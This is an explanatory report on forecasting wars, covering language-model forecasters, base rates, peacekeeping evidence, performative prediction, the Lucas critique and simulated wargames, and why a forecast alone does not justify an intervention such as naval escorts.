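| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

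Only 8 of the 57.5 alarms, about 14 per cent, are real. An official who hears that the model "detects 80 per cent of wars" may well take an alarm to mean an 80 per cent chance of war, which is nearly six times too high. Simple accuracy is also a poor guide, because this model is right in about 95 per cent of country-months, while one that never raises an alarm is right in 99 per cent.

The alarms are still useful, because the probability of war is 14 per cent after an alarm, compared with 1 per cent overall. But they barely improve the Brier score. If the model gives 14 per cent when it raises an alarm and 0.2 per cent otherwise, its score is about 0.0089, compared with 0.0099 for the model that never raises one. Mittermaier and colleagues had this problem with their own scores. They used simulated data to check whether such small differences could reflect substantial differences in forecast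 quality, and concluded that they probably did.

The same calculation helps to explain Scognamillo's experience. If the model monitors only countries where fighting flares up in one month out of ten, and still catches 80 per cent of flare-ups and raises false alarms in 5 per cent of quiet months, then 64 per cent of its alarms are real. That share is higher than before only because the base rate is ten times as high.

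Whether 14 per cent is good enough depends on how people respond to an alarm. Fifty false alarms in six months are tolerable if each takes up an analyst's afternoon, but not if a government sends a warship each time. Publishing an alarm can also affect the outcome. Scognamillo worries that a forecast of unrest will tempt some governments to crack down in advance, and the migration agency published its Somali forecast in less geographical detail than it had available. If a warning led to successful mediation, it would appear in the table as a false alarm.

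### Language models as forecasters

Given a question that defines an event and sets a date, a forecasting system built on a language model usually starts by writing search queries. It collects recent articles and passes the relevant parts to the model, which writes out reasons for and against and then gives a probability. Because the model can give a different answer each time, the system repeats the question, perhaps with other wording or other models, and combines the results. For example, answers of 10, 12, 15, 18 and 45 per cent have an average of 20 per cent and a median of 15 per cent. Combining the answers removes much of the random variation, but it does not remove an error that all five share because they relied on the same misleading article.

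Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a blog post from the summer of 2026, describes how one such system, from the company FutureSearch, forecast whether Americans' rate of colds and other respiratory infections would halve by 2040. Within two minutes the system had started three subsidiary agents and read 16 websites. After five minutes it estimated a 7 per cent chance and cited 212 sources, at a cost of $8. A rival system, Preseen, gave 8.8 per cent, and a human expert gave 5 to 10 per cent. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but all three could be wrong, and nobody will know until 2040.

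Recent news does not always improve a language model's conflict forecasts. Nemkova and colleagues asked GPT-4 to forecast monthly conflict deaths between 2020 and 2024, with and without summaries of the previous three months' news and figures. The summaries cut its average error from 176 deaths to 97 for Iran and from 218 to 94 for Israel. The error rose from 326 to 363 for Somalia and did not change for Ethiopia. GPT-4 also became worse at predicting the direction of the trend in Iran. Much better models have since replaced GPT-4, but the experiment is a reason to test whether retrieval helps in each country.

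AI forecasting has improved quickly. In 2024, language models did substantially worse than expert humans on ForecastBench, an ongoing test that draws some of its questions from ACLED's data. *AI For Strategic Warning*, published in April 2025 by the Washington think tank SCSP, found no AI system that could reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints. By May 2026, ordinary commercial models were approaching the accuracy of the combined forecast from users of Metaculus, a website that collects and scores predictions. Those users are mostly keen amateurs, so they are harder to match than the general public.

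Astral Codex Ten estimated that in July the best AI systems scored about 31 points on Metaculus's scale, still behind the 36 of Metaculus's professional forecasters. It reached the 31 by extrapolating the trend for ordinary models to July and adding nine months of progress to account for specialised search software. Metaculus had estimated the size of that advantage about nine months earlier. If the models keep gaining about 0.9 points a month, they would catch up with the professionals around the end of 2026.

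Results from direct contests are similar but very noisy. In the spring Metaculus Cup, which had about fifty questions, humans came first and second and Preseen's system third. Partway through the summer cup, Preseen's system was 40th, and only two of the spring's top ten humans were in the top ten again, along with two of the spring's AI systems. Fifty questions are evidently too few to rank such closely matched forecasters reliably.

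It is unclear whether AI models will become much more accurate than human forecasters. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because much of the remaining error comes from chance, which no forecaster can remove. Astral Codex Ten generally disagrees with them but could find no decisive refutation. If they are right, better models will make forecasts of war cheaper and faster but only slightly more accurate.

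### Political and economic questions in the 2026 war

Tests on past events can overstate a language model's accuracy, because the model may have learned the outcomes in training. Li, Li and Zhou (2026) avoided this in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* by testing models on a war that began after the models' training ended. They chose 11 points between 27 February and 6 March 2026, from the eve of the American and Israeli strikes on Iran to an Iranian apology to neighbouring countries. At each point they gave the models only news published before it, which grew from 158 articles at the start to 1,787 by the end. They asked 42 questions with checkable answers and allowed at least a week for each event to happen.

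The models were more reliable on economic and logistical questions than on political ones. They reasoned sensibly, for example, that Iran could close the Strait of Hormuz without sinking every tanker, since insurers would stop covering the ships. Their political forecasts differed from model to model, and a single model's forecasts were sometimes inconsistent. On 27 February the models generally rated American strikes as likely, but on a separate question GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash also gave relatively high probabilities to Washington putting sanctions or diplomacy first, citing reports of progress at the Geneva talks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more consistent. Gemini gave a much higher probability than the others that Britain would join the war, apparently because opposition politicians were demanding it, although Britain had no warships in the Gulf.

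Some of the gap may come from differences in how hard the questions were. One economic question was whether attacks on tankers and a refinery could lead to significant volatility in oil prices, which almost anyone would get right, and few of the political questions were so easy. The 42 questions also cover only eight days of a single war, so one misjudgement about Iran's leaders could make several answers wrong. Li and colleagues describe the exercise as a study of reasoning rather than a conventional benchmark. Still, the pattern is plausible, and it is a problem for a minister considering escorts, who mainly needs to know what the neighbour's leaders will do.

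### Iran as a test

By the end of 2025, at least two months before the strikes, PRIO had published VIEWS's list of the ten countries with the most expected battle deaths in 2026. Iran was not on it. Burkina Faso, in tenth place, had 1,200 expected deaths, so the central estimate for Iran must have been about that or lower. ACLED's *Raleigh Report* (2026) counted 1,347 deaths in Iran in the first 32 days of the war. ACLED and UCDP count deaths differently, but in roughly a month Iran had probably passed Burkina Faso's forecast for the whole year.

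The past data available to VIEWS suggested a lower risk. According to UCDP, Israeli and American strikes killed nearly 1,200 people in Iran in June 2025, before a ceasefire ended that war on 24 June. Deaths in the long-running insurgency in the south-east halved, from over 100 in 2024 to around 50 in 2025. For a model that learns mainly from past violence, this would amount to one short spike and then quiet. Forecasts based on newspaper text may have done somewhat better. Conflict Forecast reported on its social media feed that its text model had shown a steady rise in Iran's risk since 2022, although a rise over several years does not indicate when to expect an attack. Conflict Forecast acknowledged that the resulting conflict was external, not internal.

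The missing place on the list does not prove that VIEWS was wrong. The published figures are averages over many possible years, and an average can hide a serious risk. If a model gave Iran a 10 per cent chance of a war with 5,000 deaths and otherwise expected 100, its average would be

0.10 × 5,000 + 0.90 × 100 = 590,

which is about half of what Iran needed to make the top ten. A minister would want to know about the 10 per cent. Hegre argued in an article for CIDOB (2025), a Barcelona research centre, that forecasts covering the whole range of outcomes will be far more useful. VIEWS also updates its forecasts every month, and its figure for Sudan had more than doubled in the month before the list came out, so a February estimate for Iran might have been higher.

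People who followed the news could see the war coming by then. On 27 February, the day before the strikes, analysts in ACLED's *Q&A* (2026) discussed an American attack as a looming threat. UnHerd (2026) reported that forecasters at the Swift Centre had rated armed conflict significantly likelier than the betting market Polymarket did. Comparing these judgements directly with a list from the previous year would be unfair, but they do show the importance of evidence such as a military build-up, which is obvious to newspaper readers but doesn't appear in a table of past deaths, population and vegetation.

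In May 2026 The Economist asked RAND, an American research organisation, whether its Integrated Strategic Forecasting system predicted a popular uprising in Iran. The system put the chance that the regime would collapse or be replaced by the end of the year at 20 per cent, which The Economist noted was higher than many experts would go. The forecast used no classified intelligence, and nobody had vetted its inputs or outputs, which RAND's staff would normally do for a government client. Anthony Vassalo, who leads RAND's work on prediction technology, nevertheless called the system "the better crystal ball".

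The Economist describes an AI system that RAND completed in February. RAND's method paper, *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, by Agachi, Jørgensen and Hickman, describes a process involving many more people. Experts write scenarios, break them down into drivers and observable signals, and turn the signals into precise questions. A crowd of forecasters then gives probabilities, which the team feeds back into the scenarios before briefing policymakers. RAND may have automated these steps, which would reconcile the two accounts, but neither explains how the system arrived at 20 per cent.

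The automated version also has no public track record. RAND's crowd-forecasting programme, which developed the method, has closed. Its archive lists 3,433 forecasters and 298 scored questions, according to RAND, but people made those forecasts, so the scores are not evidence of how accurate the software is without them.

A base rate provides a rough check on RAND's figure. Nuño Sempere of the forecasting group Sentinel counted regime changes in countries around Iran over 25 years and found a rate of 2 to 4 per cent a year. That is 1.3 to 2.5 per cent for the seven and a half months left after The Economist's report, so RAND's figure is 8 to 16 times the base rate. Some increase is clearly justified for a country at war whose supreme leader had just been killed. The size of the increase is a matter of judgement, and Sempere said that two of Sentinel's own good forecasters were at opposite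 extremes. The probability also depends on what counts as replacement. Mojtaba Khamenei had already become supreme leader in March, which most people would call a succession within the same regime.

If the regime survives to the end of the year, the 20 per cent forecast will have a Brier score of 0.04, and a forecast at the base rate of 2.5 per cent will score 0.0006. If the regime falls, the scores will be 0.64 and 0.95. Either outcome is a single result, so it will reveal little about the system, and even a long record of good scores would not show a minister what sanctions or escorts would achieve. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026), also published by RAND, recommends that analysts use forecasting alongside, and not in place of, existing methods such as scenario planning and teams that argue the adversary's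 side.

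## Why a forecast does not show that an intervention would work

A forecast that war is likely often becomes the opening step in an argument for doing something about it. Written out in full, the argument needs five premises:

1. War is likely if the government does nothing.
2. War would do great harm.
3. The intervention would make war less likely.
4. The harm that the intervention averts would be greater than its cost.
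5. No other option would do better.

If all five claims hold, the government should intervene, provided that the act is lawful. A forecast addresses only the claim about how likely war is, and it does so imperfectly, because the 30 per cent headline figure in the escort case already included a guess about what the minister would do. The claim that the intervention would make war less likely is usually the hardest to support, and it is easy to leave out because "war is likely, so we must act" sounds like a complete argument.

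### The decision rule

Let p₀ be the probability of war if the government stays out and p₁ the probability if it acts. Let L be the loss from a war and C the cost of acting. Staying out has an expected loss of p₀ × L, and acting has an expected loss of p₁ × L + C. Acting is therefore better when

(p₀ − p₁) × L > C.

This repeats the earlier test of the simulated 12-point reduction but splits the reduction into its two probabilities. A forecast supplies only one of them, p₀, at best.

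Suppose that in the escort case a war would be a loss of 100 and sending the escorts would be a loss of 10 on the same scale. The escorts are then worth sending only if they cut the risk of war by more than 10 percentage points. Suppose also that the true risk without them is 35 per cent, so staying out has an expected loss of 35.

| What the escorts do | Risk of war with escorts | Expected loss, including their cost | Compared with staying out |
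|---|---|---|---|
| Calm the dispute a good deal | 20 per cent | 30 | 5 better |
| Calm it slightly | 30 per cent | 40 | 5 worse |
| Change nothing | 35 per cent | 45 | 10 worse |
| Provoke the neighbour | 45 per cent | 55 | 20 worse |

The forecast is the same in every row. The escorts could provoke the neighbour, which may think the warships are there to cover a landing, or may decide to attack before more of them arrive. If they do provoke it, the escorts are a worse choice the more terrible the war would be. With a loss from war of 200 instead of 100, they would leave the government 30 worse off instead of 20. "The stakes are too high to do nothing" is therefore a poor argument when nobody knows whether the act raises or lowers the risk. A minister who thinks the top and bottom rows equally likely should expect an average reduction of only 2.5 points, well short of the 10 needed to break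 even when the loss from war is 100.

This case for escorts requires them to cut the risk by more than 10 points. A forecast of 8 per cent rules that out, because escorts can't remove more than 8 points of risk. A forecast of 80 per cent leaves room for a large enough cut but doesn't show that escorts would achieve it.

Sending escorts makes more sense when the danger is greater if they remove a fixed share of the risk. If they always removed a third, they would cut a risk of 35 per cent by nearly 12 points and a risk of 15 per cent by only 5, so they would pass the test in the more dangerous crisis and fail it in the other. But the one-third figure is an assumption about the effect of escorts, and the forecast does not contain it. It is also plausible that escorts would reduce the risk by less in the more dangerous crisis, since a few frigates may change very little once both armies have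 mobilised.

### Where peacekeepers go

Earlier cases can give a misleading picture of what an intervention does, although they are the obvious place to look. Peacekeeping has a much longer record of such cases than escorts do. An invented set of 200 crises, half severe and half mild, shows how such a record can mislead.

| | Crises with peacekeepers | Wars | Crises without peacekeepers | Wars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
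| Severe | 80 | 36 (45 per cent) | 20 | 12 (60 per cent) |
| Mild | 20 | 1 (5 per cent) | 80 | 8 (10 per cent) |
| All | 100 | 37 (37 per cent) | 100 | 20 (20 per cent) |

Peacekeepers lower the risk of war by 15 points in severe crises and by 5 in mild ones. In the bottom row, they seem to raise it by 17 points because most of the crises with peacekeepers were severe to begin with, while most of those without were mild. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

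To estimate the effect, an analyst compares like with like and then averages over the whole set of crises, half of which are severe:

with peacekeepers: 0.5 × 45 per cent + 0.5 × 5 per cent = 25 per cent

without peacekeepers: 0.5 × 60 per cent + 0.5 × 10 per cent = 35 per cent.

On average, peacekeepers lower the risk of war by 10 points. In the notation of the escort case, P(war | peacekeepers) is 37 per cent, but P(war | do(peacekeepers)) is 25 per cent. If war causes a loss of 100 and a mission costs 10, a mission would be worthwhile in a severe crisis but not in a mild one.

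A forecaster has no reason to make this correction. If the forecaster knows only that peacekeepers are present in a crisis, 37 per cent is the right answer, and a long run of such forecasts would be perfectly calibrated. The presence of peacekeepers indicates danger, much as a line of ambulances indicates an accident. But a minister would be wrong to read the same figure as a prediction of what would happen if the government sent peacekeepers.

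The correction also works only because severity is the one thing in this example that affects both where peacekeepers go and where war breaks out. If peacekeepers also tended to go to countries whose leaders had privately decided to make peace, comparing severe crises with and without peacekeepers would overstate their effect, and an analyst could hardly adjust for a decision that nobody recorded.

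Virginia Page Fortna's *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?* (2004) examined 115 cases of peace after civil wars since 1944. War resumed in 42 per cent of the cases without peacekeepers and 39 per cent of those with them. When only UN missions were counted as peacekeeping, the figures were 40 per cent without and 43 per cent with. Neither difference was statistically significant, so at first glance peacekeeping seems to have had almost no effect.

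Among cases since the end of the Cold War, peace failed at nearly the same rate with UN peacekeepers (9 of 25) as without them (11 of 30). But the UN seldom sends peacekeepers after one side has won outright, and peace tends to last longer after a clear victory. When Fortna excluded wars with a clear winner, peace failed in 8 of 23 cases with peacekeepers and 8 of 16 without. These 39 cases are too few to settle much on their own, but after controlling for other differences between the wars, Fortna concluded that peacekeeping makes an important contribution to keeping the peace.

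The bias could also run in the other direction. Diplomats often say that the UN should go only where there is a peace to keep. If it followed that advice, it would pick the easy cases, and its record would make peacekeeping look more effective than it is. Earlier studies disagreed about whether peacekeeping worked at all. Two used the same data set but different statistical methods. One found that UN operations made a positive difference, while the other found no significant effect on how long peace lasted.

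### Forecasts that change what they predict

People also act on forecasts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is supposed to predict. In their example of a self-fulfilling forecast, a bank judges that an applicant is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A prediction of where crimes will happen can be self-defeating, because it brings in police who may deter them.

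The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought in 1928 that this problem made economic forecasting impossible with theory and statistics alone. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, describe the reply that Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, gave in 1954. Let R(f) be the outcome that follows when somebody publishes the forecast f. The forecast comes true if

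f = R(f).

At least one such forecast always exists if R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

Some invented figures show what this means for a warning of war. Suppose the risk is 60 per cent if there is no warning, and that mediators work harder the higher the published risk, so that each point in the forecast takes half a point off the risk:

R(f) = 60 − 0.5 × f.

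If the forecasters publish 60 per cent, the risk falls to 30 per cent and the warning looks exaggerated. If they publish 40 per cent, the risk falls to 40 per cent, so a warning can be accurate and still prevent wars. But 40 per cent is the risk after the mediators have acted. The risk if nobody acts is 60 per cent, which is the p₀ in the decision rule, and an official who uses the published forecast instead will underestimate it by 20 points.

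Warnings can provoke wars as well. The neighbour may mobilise when it reads that war is coming, or the ally may decide to strike first. Suppose the risk without a warning is 10 per cent and each point in the forecast adds 0.8 of a point:

R(f) = 10 + 0.8 × f.

The accurate forecast is now 50 per cent, since 10 + 40 = 50. War would follow about half of such warnings, so the forecasters would have an excellent record, even though their warnings had helped cause most of the wars.

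Governments often make yes-or-no decisions based on forecasts, and then there may be no forecast that matches the resulting risk. Suppose a government sends mediators only when the forecast risk is at least 50 per cent, and mediation cuts the risk from 60 to 20 per cent. Any forecast of 50 per cent or more leads to a risk of 20 per cent, and any lower forecast leaves the risk at 60 per cent. The 1954 result does not apply because the risk drops abruptly when the forecast reaches 50 per cent.

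Modellers usually deal with a changing world by retraining their models on newer data. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges under certain conditions, one of which is that the world doesn't react too strongly to a change in the model. In the mediator example, if the forecasters start at 60 per cent and each time publish the risk that followed their previous warning, their next forecasts are 30, 45, 37.5 and 41.25, and they approach 40. If the mediators reacted three times as strongly, with R(f) = 100 − 1.5 × f, a forecast of 40 per cent would still be correct, but the forecasters might never reach it. Starting at 50, they would publish 25, then 62.5, then about 6, then about 91.

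A forecast that has stabilised may still be a bad guide to what the government should do. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such a stable point to an echo chamber, because the data that arrive after people act on the model give no reason to change it. They also distinguish two ways to make predictions more accurate. Learning means getting better at predicting the world as it is, while steering means moving the world towards outcomes that the model predicts well. If a warning pushes a crisis from a 50 per cent risk of war to 95 per cent, and the forecasters publish 95, their expected Brier score improves from 0.25 to about 0.05. Learning something new about the crisis could have improved the score by the same amount.

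A classified forecast can still change the events it predicts. Grunberg and Modigliani contrasted public predictions with private ones, which have no effect on events. A classified forecast is private in this sense only if its readers do not act on it, and ministers request forecasts to help them decide what to do. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that some predictions are made in order to prevent what they predict, as when a forecast of illness leads to early treatment. Most published conflict forecasts probably change very little, since armed groups are unlikely to consult them. The effect should be largest when a forecast reaches someone who commands military forces.

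### Opponents who adapt

An opponent can adapt to a policy even if nobody publishes a forecast. The classic statement of this problem is the Lucas critique, from economics. In the early 1970s, large statistical models of the economy forecast the next few quarters quite well, and they also implied that a country could permanently lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that the models could not support that conclusion, however well they forecast.

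The models predicted next year's economy from this year's economy, the government's policy and fixed numbers describing how people behave, such as the share of their income they spend. To compare two policies, economists changed the policy and left the numbers alone. But people's behavior depends partly on what they expect the government to do, so a new policy changes the numbers too. For example, unexpected inflation may raise output for a while, but if the government makes inflation its policy, workers and firms come to expect it and the gain disappears. Lucas concluded that the features behind success in short-term forecasting are "unrelated to quantitative policy evaluation".

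The same thing could easily happen in the strait. Suppose the escort tool was trained on data from years when no foreign navy was present and the neighbour's patrol boats stopped tankers at the narrowest point in daylight. The model may predict the boats' movements very well. But once warships are stationed at the narrows, the neighbour can lay mines at night or stop tankers further along the coast. The ally may also bargain harder with a foreign fleet behind it. If these responses halve a 12-point reduction, the remaining 6 points no longer justify the escort.

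An opponent may also learn to fool the model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) classifies adversarial attacks as another form of performative prediction. In these attacks, somebody changes a model's input as little as possible to change its output. A navy that knows which ships' movements set off an alarm could keep those ships in port until the last moment.

How much of this applies to foreign policy is debatable. Lucas assumed that people respond optimally to lasting rules, but a government close to war may be confused or divided, and a surprise deployment gives it little time to respond. A neighbour also can't switch to mines if it has none. Lucas accepted that the problem only occasionally matters for short-term forecasts, but he rejected the idea that predictions about a new policy would stay roughly right for even the first few quarters. For example, if a government announced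 a temporary income tax surcharge, people would immediately start spending a larger share of their after-tax income because they would know the surcharge would end.

As a remedy, Lucas proposed comparing rules that the government has announced and everyone understands, because people's responses to such rules are easier to predict. A navy that relies on surprise would find this hard to do, but the same reasoning suggests that the effect of a published escort policy with clear conditions for opening fire would be easier to estimate than that of an improvised one.

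### The outcome that nobody sees

Suppose the minister sends the escorts and there is no war. The minister will probably say the escorts worked, and critics will say there was never going to be a war. Both accounts fit what happened, because crises come in four types and the record doesn't show which type this one was.

| Type of crisis | Without escorts | With escorts |
|---|---|---|
| Peace either way | Peace | Peace |
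| Escorts prevent war | War | Peace |
| Escorts provoke war | Peace | War |
| War either way | War | War |

Once the escorts have sailed, nobody can observe what would have happened without them. If peace follows, they either prevented a war or were unnecessary, and if war follows, they either provoked it or failed to stop it. This differs from not knowing a fact that could be discovered. *When Can History Be Our Guide?* (King and Zeng 2007) points out that in early 2003 Saddam Hussein was either alive or dead, and that searchers could find out which, even though the world did not know. No search could establish how much Syria would have traded that year without the Iraq war, because a 2003 without the war never existed.

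Once the escorts have sailed, nobody can check the tool's 35 per cent forecast of what would have happened without them, so even a large error would go unnoticed. A mistaken forecast of 90 per cent, for example, would have made the case for sending them look overwhelming. Other crises in which governments stayed out offer a fair check on the forecast only if they were about as severe.

An experiment would help a great deal, but no government is going to decide on deployments by tossing a coin. If governments did so in several hundred similar crises, and war followed in 20 per cent of those with escorts and 35 per cent of those without, the average effect would be a reduction of about 15 percentage points. That average could mean that escorts prevented war in 15 crises out of 100 and provoked none, or that they prevented 35 wars and provoked 20. The difference would presumably matter to a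 minister deciding whether to send them.

People tend to be overconfident when they fill in the missing outcome. At a June 2026 conference reported by Harvard Kennedy School (2026), the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock said that experts often have very limited ability to predict but great confidence in the explanations they construct afterwards. Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official, argued at the same event that disaster managers should measure success by the harm they avoid, such as 4,000 deaths instead of 100,000. This is the right measure, and the decision rule uses it too. But officials can count only the 4,000 deaths, and somebody has to estimate the 100,000 that would otherwise have occurred. Kayyem wanted prediction to take her "up to the point of decision" and no further, with a human responsible for what followed, but that human would still need an estimate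 of what the act would do.

### Decisions that need only a forecast

Forecasts can still be useful for decisions. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) compares two people. One faces a drought and is deciding whether to pay for a rain dance, so they need to know whether rain dances cause rain. The other sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella. An umbrella doesn't affect the weather, so the second person needs to know only the chance of rain.

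They put the distinction into a formula. Let X be the action, Y the outcome and π the payoff, which depends on both. The change in payoff from a little more of the action is

dπ/dX = ∂π/∂X + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X).

The first term is the direct benefit of the action, such as staying dry. Its size depends on Y, so estimating it requires predicting Y. The second term is the benefit that comes from changing Y, and estimating it requires knowing how the action affects Y. An umbrella has only the direct benefit, while a rain dance could help only by changing Y.

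Kleinberg and colleagues tested the idea on hip and knee replacements for older Americans. Recovery takes months, so the operation is futile if the patient soon dies of something else. They trained a model on 65,395 patients and used it to predict deaths among another 32,695. About 4 per cent of patients died between one and twelve months after surgery, but among the tenth with the highest predicted risk, 24 per cent did. They estimated that giving those operations to other eligible patients would avoid about 10,500 futile operations a year and redirect $158 million. They excluded deaths in the first month because the surgery itself might have caused some of them, so including them would have mixed a question of cause with one of prediction.

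Storing aid near a likely war is the closest thing to an umbrella in foreign policy. Tents and medical kits in a warehouse across the border should have little effect on whether war breaks out, and their value depends heavily on whether it does. Suppose they would reduce the loss from a war by 20 and cost 3 to put in place. The rule is then

p × 20 > 3,

so the agency should act if the probability of war is above 15 per cent. A forecast of 30 per cent is enough to decide the matter, and a better forecast leads directly to a better decision. The migration agency's forecast of displacement in Somalia is useful for the same reason, since it can guide where supplies go without anyone claiming that the supplies will stop the drought.

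Even here, the figure of 20 is a claim about cause and effect. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the decision-maker already knows the payoff. That is reasonable for umbrellas but somewhat less so for aid, because armed groups may steal it, though relief agencies do have experience of how much a tent helps in a refugee camp. Other precautions are harder to classify. Evacuating one's citizens seems similar to carrying an umbrella, but the neighbour may take it as a sign that an attack is imminent.

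Escorts are part umbrella and part rain dance. Besides changing the risk of war, they may protect some tankers if war comes. Suppose this protection would reduce the loss from a war by 15, and that the escorts cut the risk from 35 to 30 per cent. Their benefit is

0.05 × 100 + 0.30 × 15 = 9.5,

which is just under their cost of 10. Nearly half of the benefit comes from protection, and a forecast helps with that part. But the calculation still needs the 5-point reduction, and if the escorts instead raised the risk by 5 points, the total benefit would be only 1.

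### Simulating a different UN policy

Researchers can estimate an intervention's effect from the historical record, but they need stronger assumptions than forecasters do. One of the most ambitious attempts is *Evaluating the Conflict-Reducing Effect of UN Peacekeeping Operations* (2019), by Hegre (the leader of VIEWS), Hultman and Mokleiv Nygård. It examines what would have happened between 2001 and 2013 if the UN had followed different peacekeeping policies.

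They trained a statistical model on data from 1960 to 2013 to estimate how peacekeeping affects the chance that a conflict inside a country starts, escalates, continues or comes back. They then chose a policy, such as no peacekeeping at all, and used the model's estimates to simulate conflicts from 2001 onwards. Simulating the whole period matters because the effects accumulate. A mission that keeps a conflict small this year also makes it easier to end a few years later, so a study that measures only the level of violence, or only how long peace lasts, would miss part of the benefit.

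The plain-language article *U.N. Peacekeeping Really Can Be Effective. Here's How We Tabulated This* (Hegre, Hultman and Nygård, 2018) reports that if the UN had stopped all peacekeeping in 2001, three or four more countries would have been in major conflict in 2013. If it had instead sent well-funded missions with strong mandates to most armed conflicts, it could have contained four or five of the largest wars of 2013, at a cost of about $17 billion a year, roughly twice what the UN was spending. According to the journal article, such a policy would have cost $200 billion over the period, reduced major conflict by up to two thirds and saved 150,000 lives, compared with no peacekeeping.

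The figures are consistent. Hegre and colleagues put the direct deaths in a typical major conflict at about 2,500 a year, so 150,000 lives correspond to 60 years of major conflict, or four to five fewer such wars at any time over 13 years. The cost is about $1.3 million for each direct death averted. Hegre and colleagues call peacekeeping clearly cost-effective, and they may well be right, because wars also kill people indirectly and wreck economies. They cite an Oxfam estimate that conflict cost Africa over $280 billion between 1990 and 2005. But that estimate covers the losses from all the wars, and the decision rule depends on the losses that peacekeepers would have prevented.

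This is much better evidence for a decision than a forecast of where war is likely, because it estimates the reduction in risk, but it rests on several assumptions. The model has to account for why missions went to some conflicts and not others, or the estimate will contain the same kind of error as the 37 and 20 per cent in the invented example. The choice of outcome also matters. Hegre and colleagues present Sierra Leone as a success, because violence fell sharply after UN peacekeepers arrived in 1999 and the conflict ended three years later. Fortna's data include the same 1999 case among those in which war resumed despite UN peacekeepers. Both descriptions can be true, because fighting resumed before the conflict ended.

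The larger policy also depends on missions working in places unlike those where the UN has usually sent them. The six major conflicts of 2013 were in Afghanistan, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Iraq, Nigeria, Pakistan and Syria. Fortna cites earlier research which found that the UN is less likely to intervene in countries with large armies, so the record probably contains few missions that resemble one to Pakistan. To show the risk of extrapolating, King and Zeng fitted a straight line and a curve to the same points. The two matched the data almost equally well but gave very different predictions outside its range. The usual margins of error did not reflect this difference, because they are calculated as if the chosen model were correct. When King and Zeng re-examined a leading study of UN peacebuilding from 2000, they found that its central conclusion about UN intervention depended heavily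 on the choice of model. This does not refute Hegre and colleagues, who used different data, but it is a reason to test their result with several models.

Lucas's objection applies as well. If the UN sent a strong mission to almost every conflict, rebels and governments would come to expect one. Some rebels might start a war in the hope of a UN-supervised settlement, and some governments might hurry to win before the peacekeepers arrived. The prospect of a mission might deter others from fighting, and the model would then underestimate the benefit. The Security Council would also have to agree to the missions, which it failed to do over Syria, and countries would have to supply perhaps twice as many troops as they do now, of the same quality.

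The estimate for ending peacekeeping is probably more reliable than the one for expanding it, because the record includes many conflicts without UN peacekeepers. The evidence that peacekeeping reduces conflict on average is fairly good, and Fortna reached a similar conclusion by a different method. The two-thirds figure is much less certain, and neither study can show what a particular mission to Syria would have done.

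## What a simulated outcome is evidence of

Hegre and colleagues estimated the rules of their peacekeeping simulation from more than fifty years of conflicts. A modeller who wants to simulate escorts in a particular strait has no such record and must write most of the rules by hand. The simulated outcome is evidence about the real strait only to the extent that those rules resemble what ships, captains and governments would do there.

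### How a simulation produces a war

A simulation runs in steps. At each step, rules for each captain or government determine what it does from the current position. Adjudication then turns these actions into results, such as a hit or a miss, which set the position for the next step.

A toy model with invented figures can reproduce the 220 wars in 1,000 runs from the escort case. The neighbour's patrol boats meet the warships 50 times in six months. At each meeting, there is a 2 per cent chance that a captain opens fire, a 50 per cent chance that the shot hits, and a 50 per cent chance that a hit leads to war. The risk from one meeting is 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.005, so the risk over all 50 is

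1 − 0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 22 per cent.

The evidence for the three probabilities is very different, even though they look alike in the formula. The navy can measure how often the gun hits by firing it at a range, but nobody can test how often the neighbour's captains would fire on a foreign warship, because the captains' orders may not exist until the warship arrives.

| Uncertain figure | Plausible range | Resulting risk of war |
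|---|---|---|
| Chance that a shot hits | 45 to 55 per cent | 20 to 24 per cent |
| Chance that a captain opens fire | 0.5 to 8 per cent | 6 to 64 per cent |

Better gunnery data would barely help the minister here. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the captains.

The same division limits GenWar, a Johns Hopkins tool whose filter stops only physical errors. Breaking Defense lists each side's tactics among the inputs, and the filter would allow an order for every patrol boat to flee at the sight of a frigate, because that is physically possible.

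Mistakes about physical matters are also easier to notice. In *What Happened When I Ran My Sustainment Wargame 1,000 Times* (2026), Joseph Chretien, a retired US Army officer, describes turning a board game about military supply into a program. The first version measured supply routes in straight lines, even through mountains. Other errors produced ghost trucks and artificial stalemates. Chretien found these errors more valuable than the final win rates, and fixed them because the results looked absurd. A wrong rule for how a foreign leader behaves may produce results that look sensible.

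### RAND's automated superpowers

The most ambitious early attempt to write rules for leaders began at RAND in April 1980. The Pentagon had concluded that its analysis of nuclear strategy was often shallow. Wargames with human teams gave a richer picture, but they were slow, covered a single scenario and could not be reproduced. *The Rand Strategy Assessment Center* (Davis and Winnefeld, 1983) describes RAND's solution of replacing some or all of the human teams with programs.

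Red Agent played the Soviet Union and Blue Agent the United States. Scenario Agent played every other country and determined whether it would lend its bases, ask for help or send troops. Force Agent tracked the world's armed forces and calculated the results of combat. Red and Blue chose among war plans that military experts had written in advance as branching sets of decisions. Before choosing, each played a smaller game inside the main one to predict the other's reply. Red's prediction relied on its own model of Blue, which could be wrong, so Red could escalate by mistake, much as a real government might.

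RAND built several programs to represent Soviet leaders, called Ivan 1, Ivan 2 and so on, because it did not claim to know how those leaders would behave. The Ivans played against Sam 1, Sam 2 and other versions of the United States. An analyst who found none of the Ivans suitable could write another. The programs were fast and repeatable, so the analyst could change one assumption at a time and see which changes altered the result.

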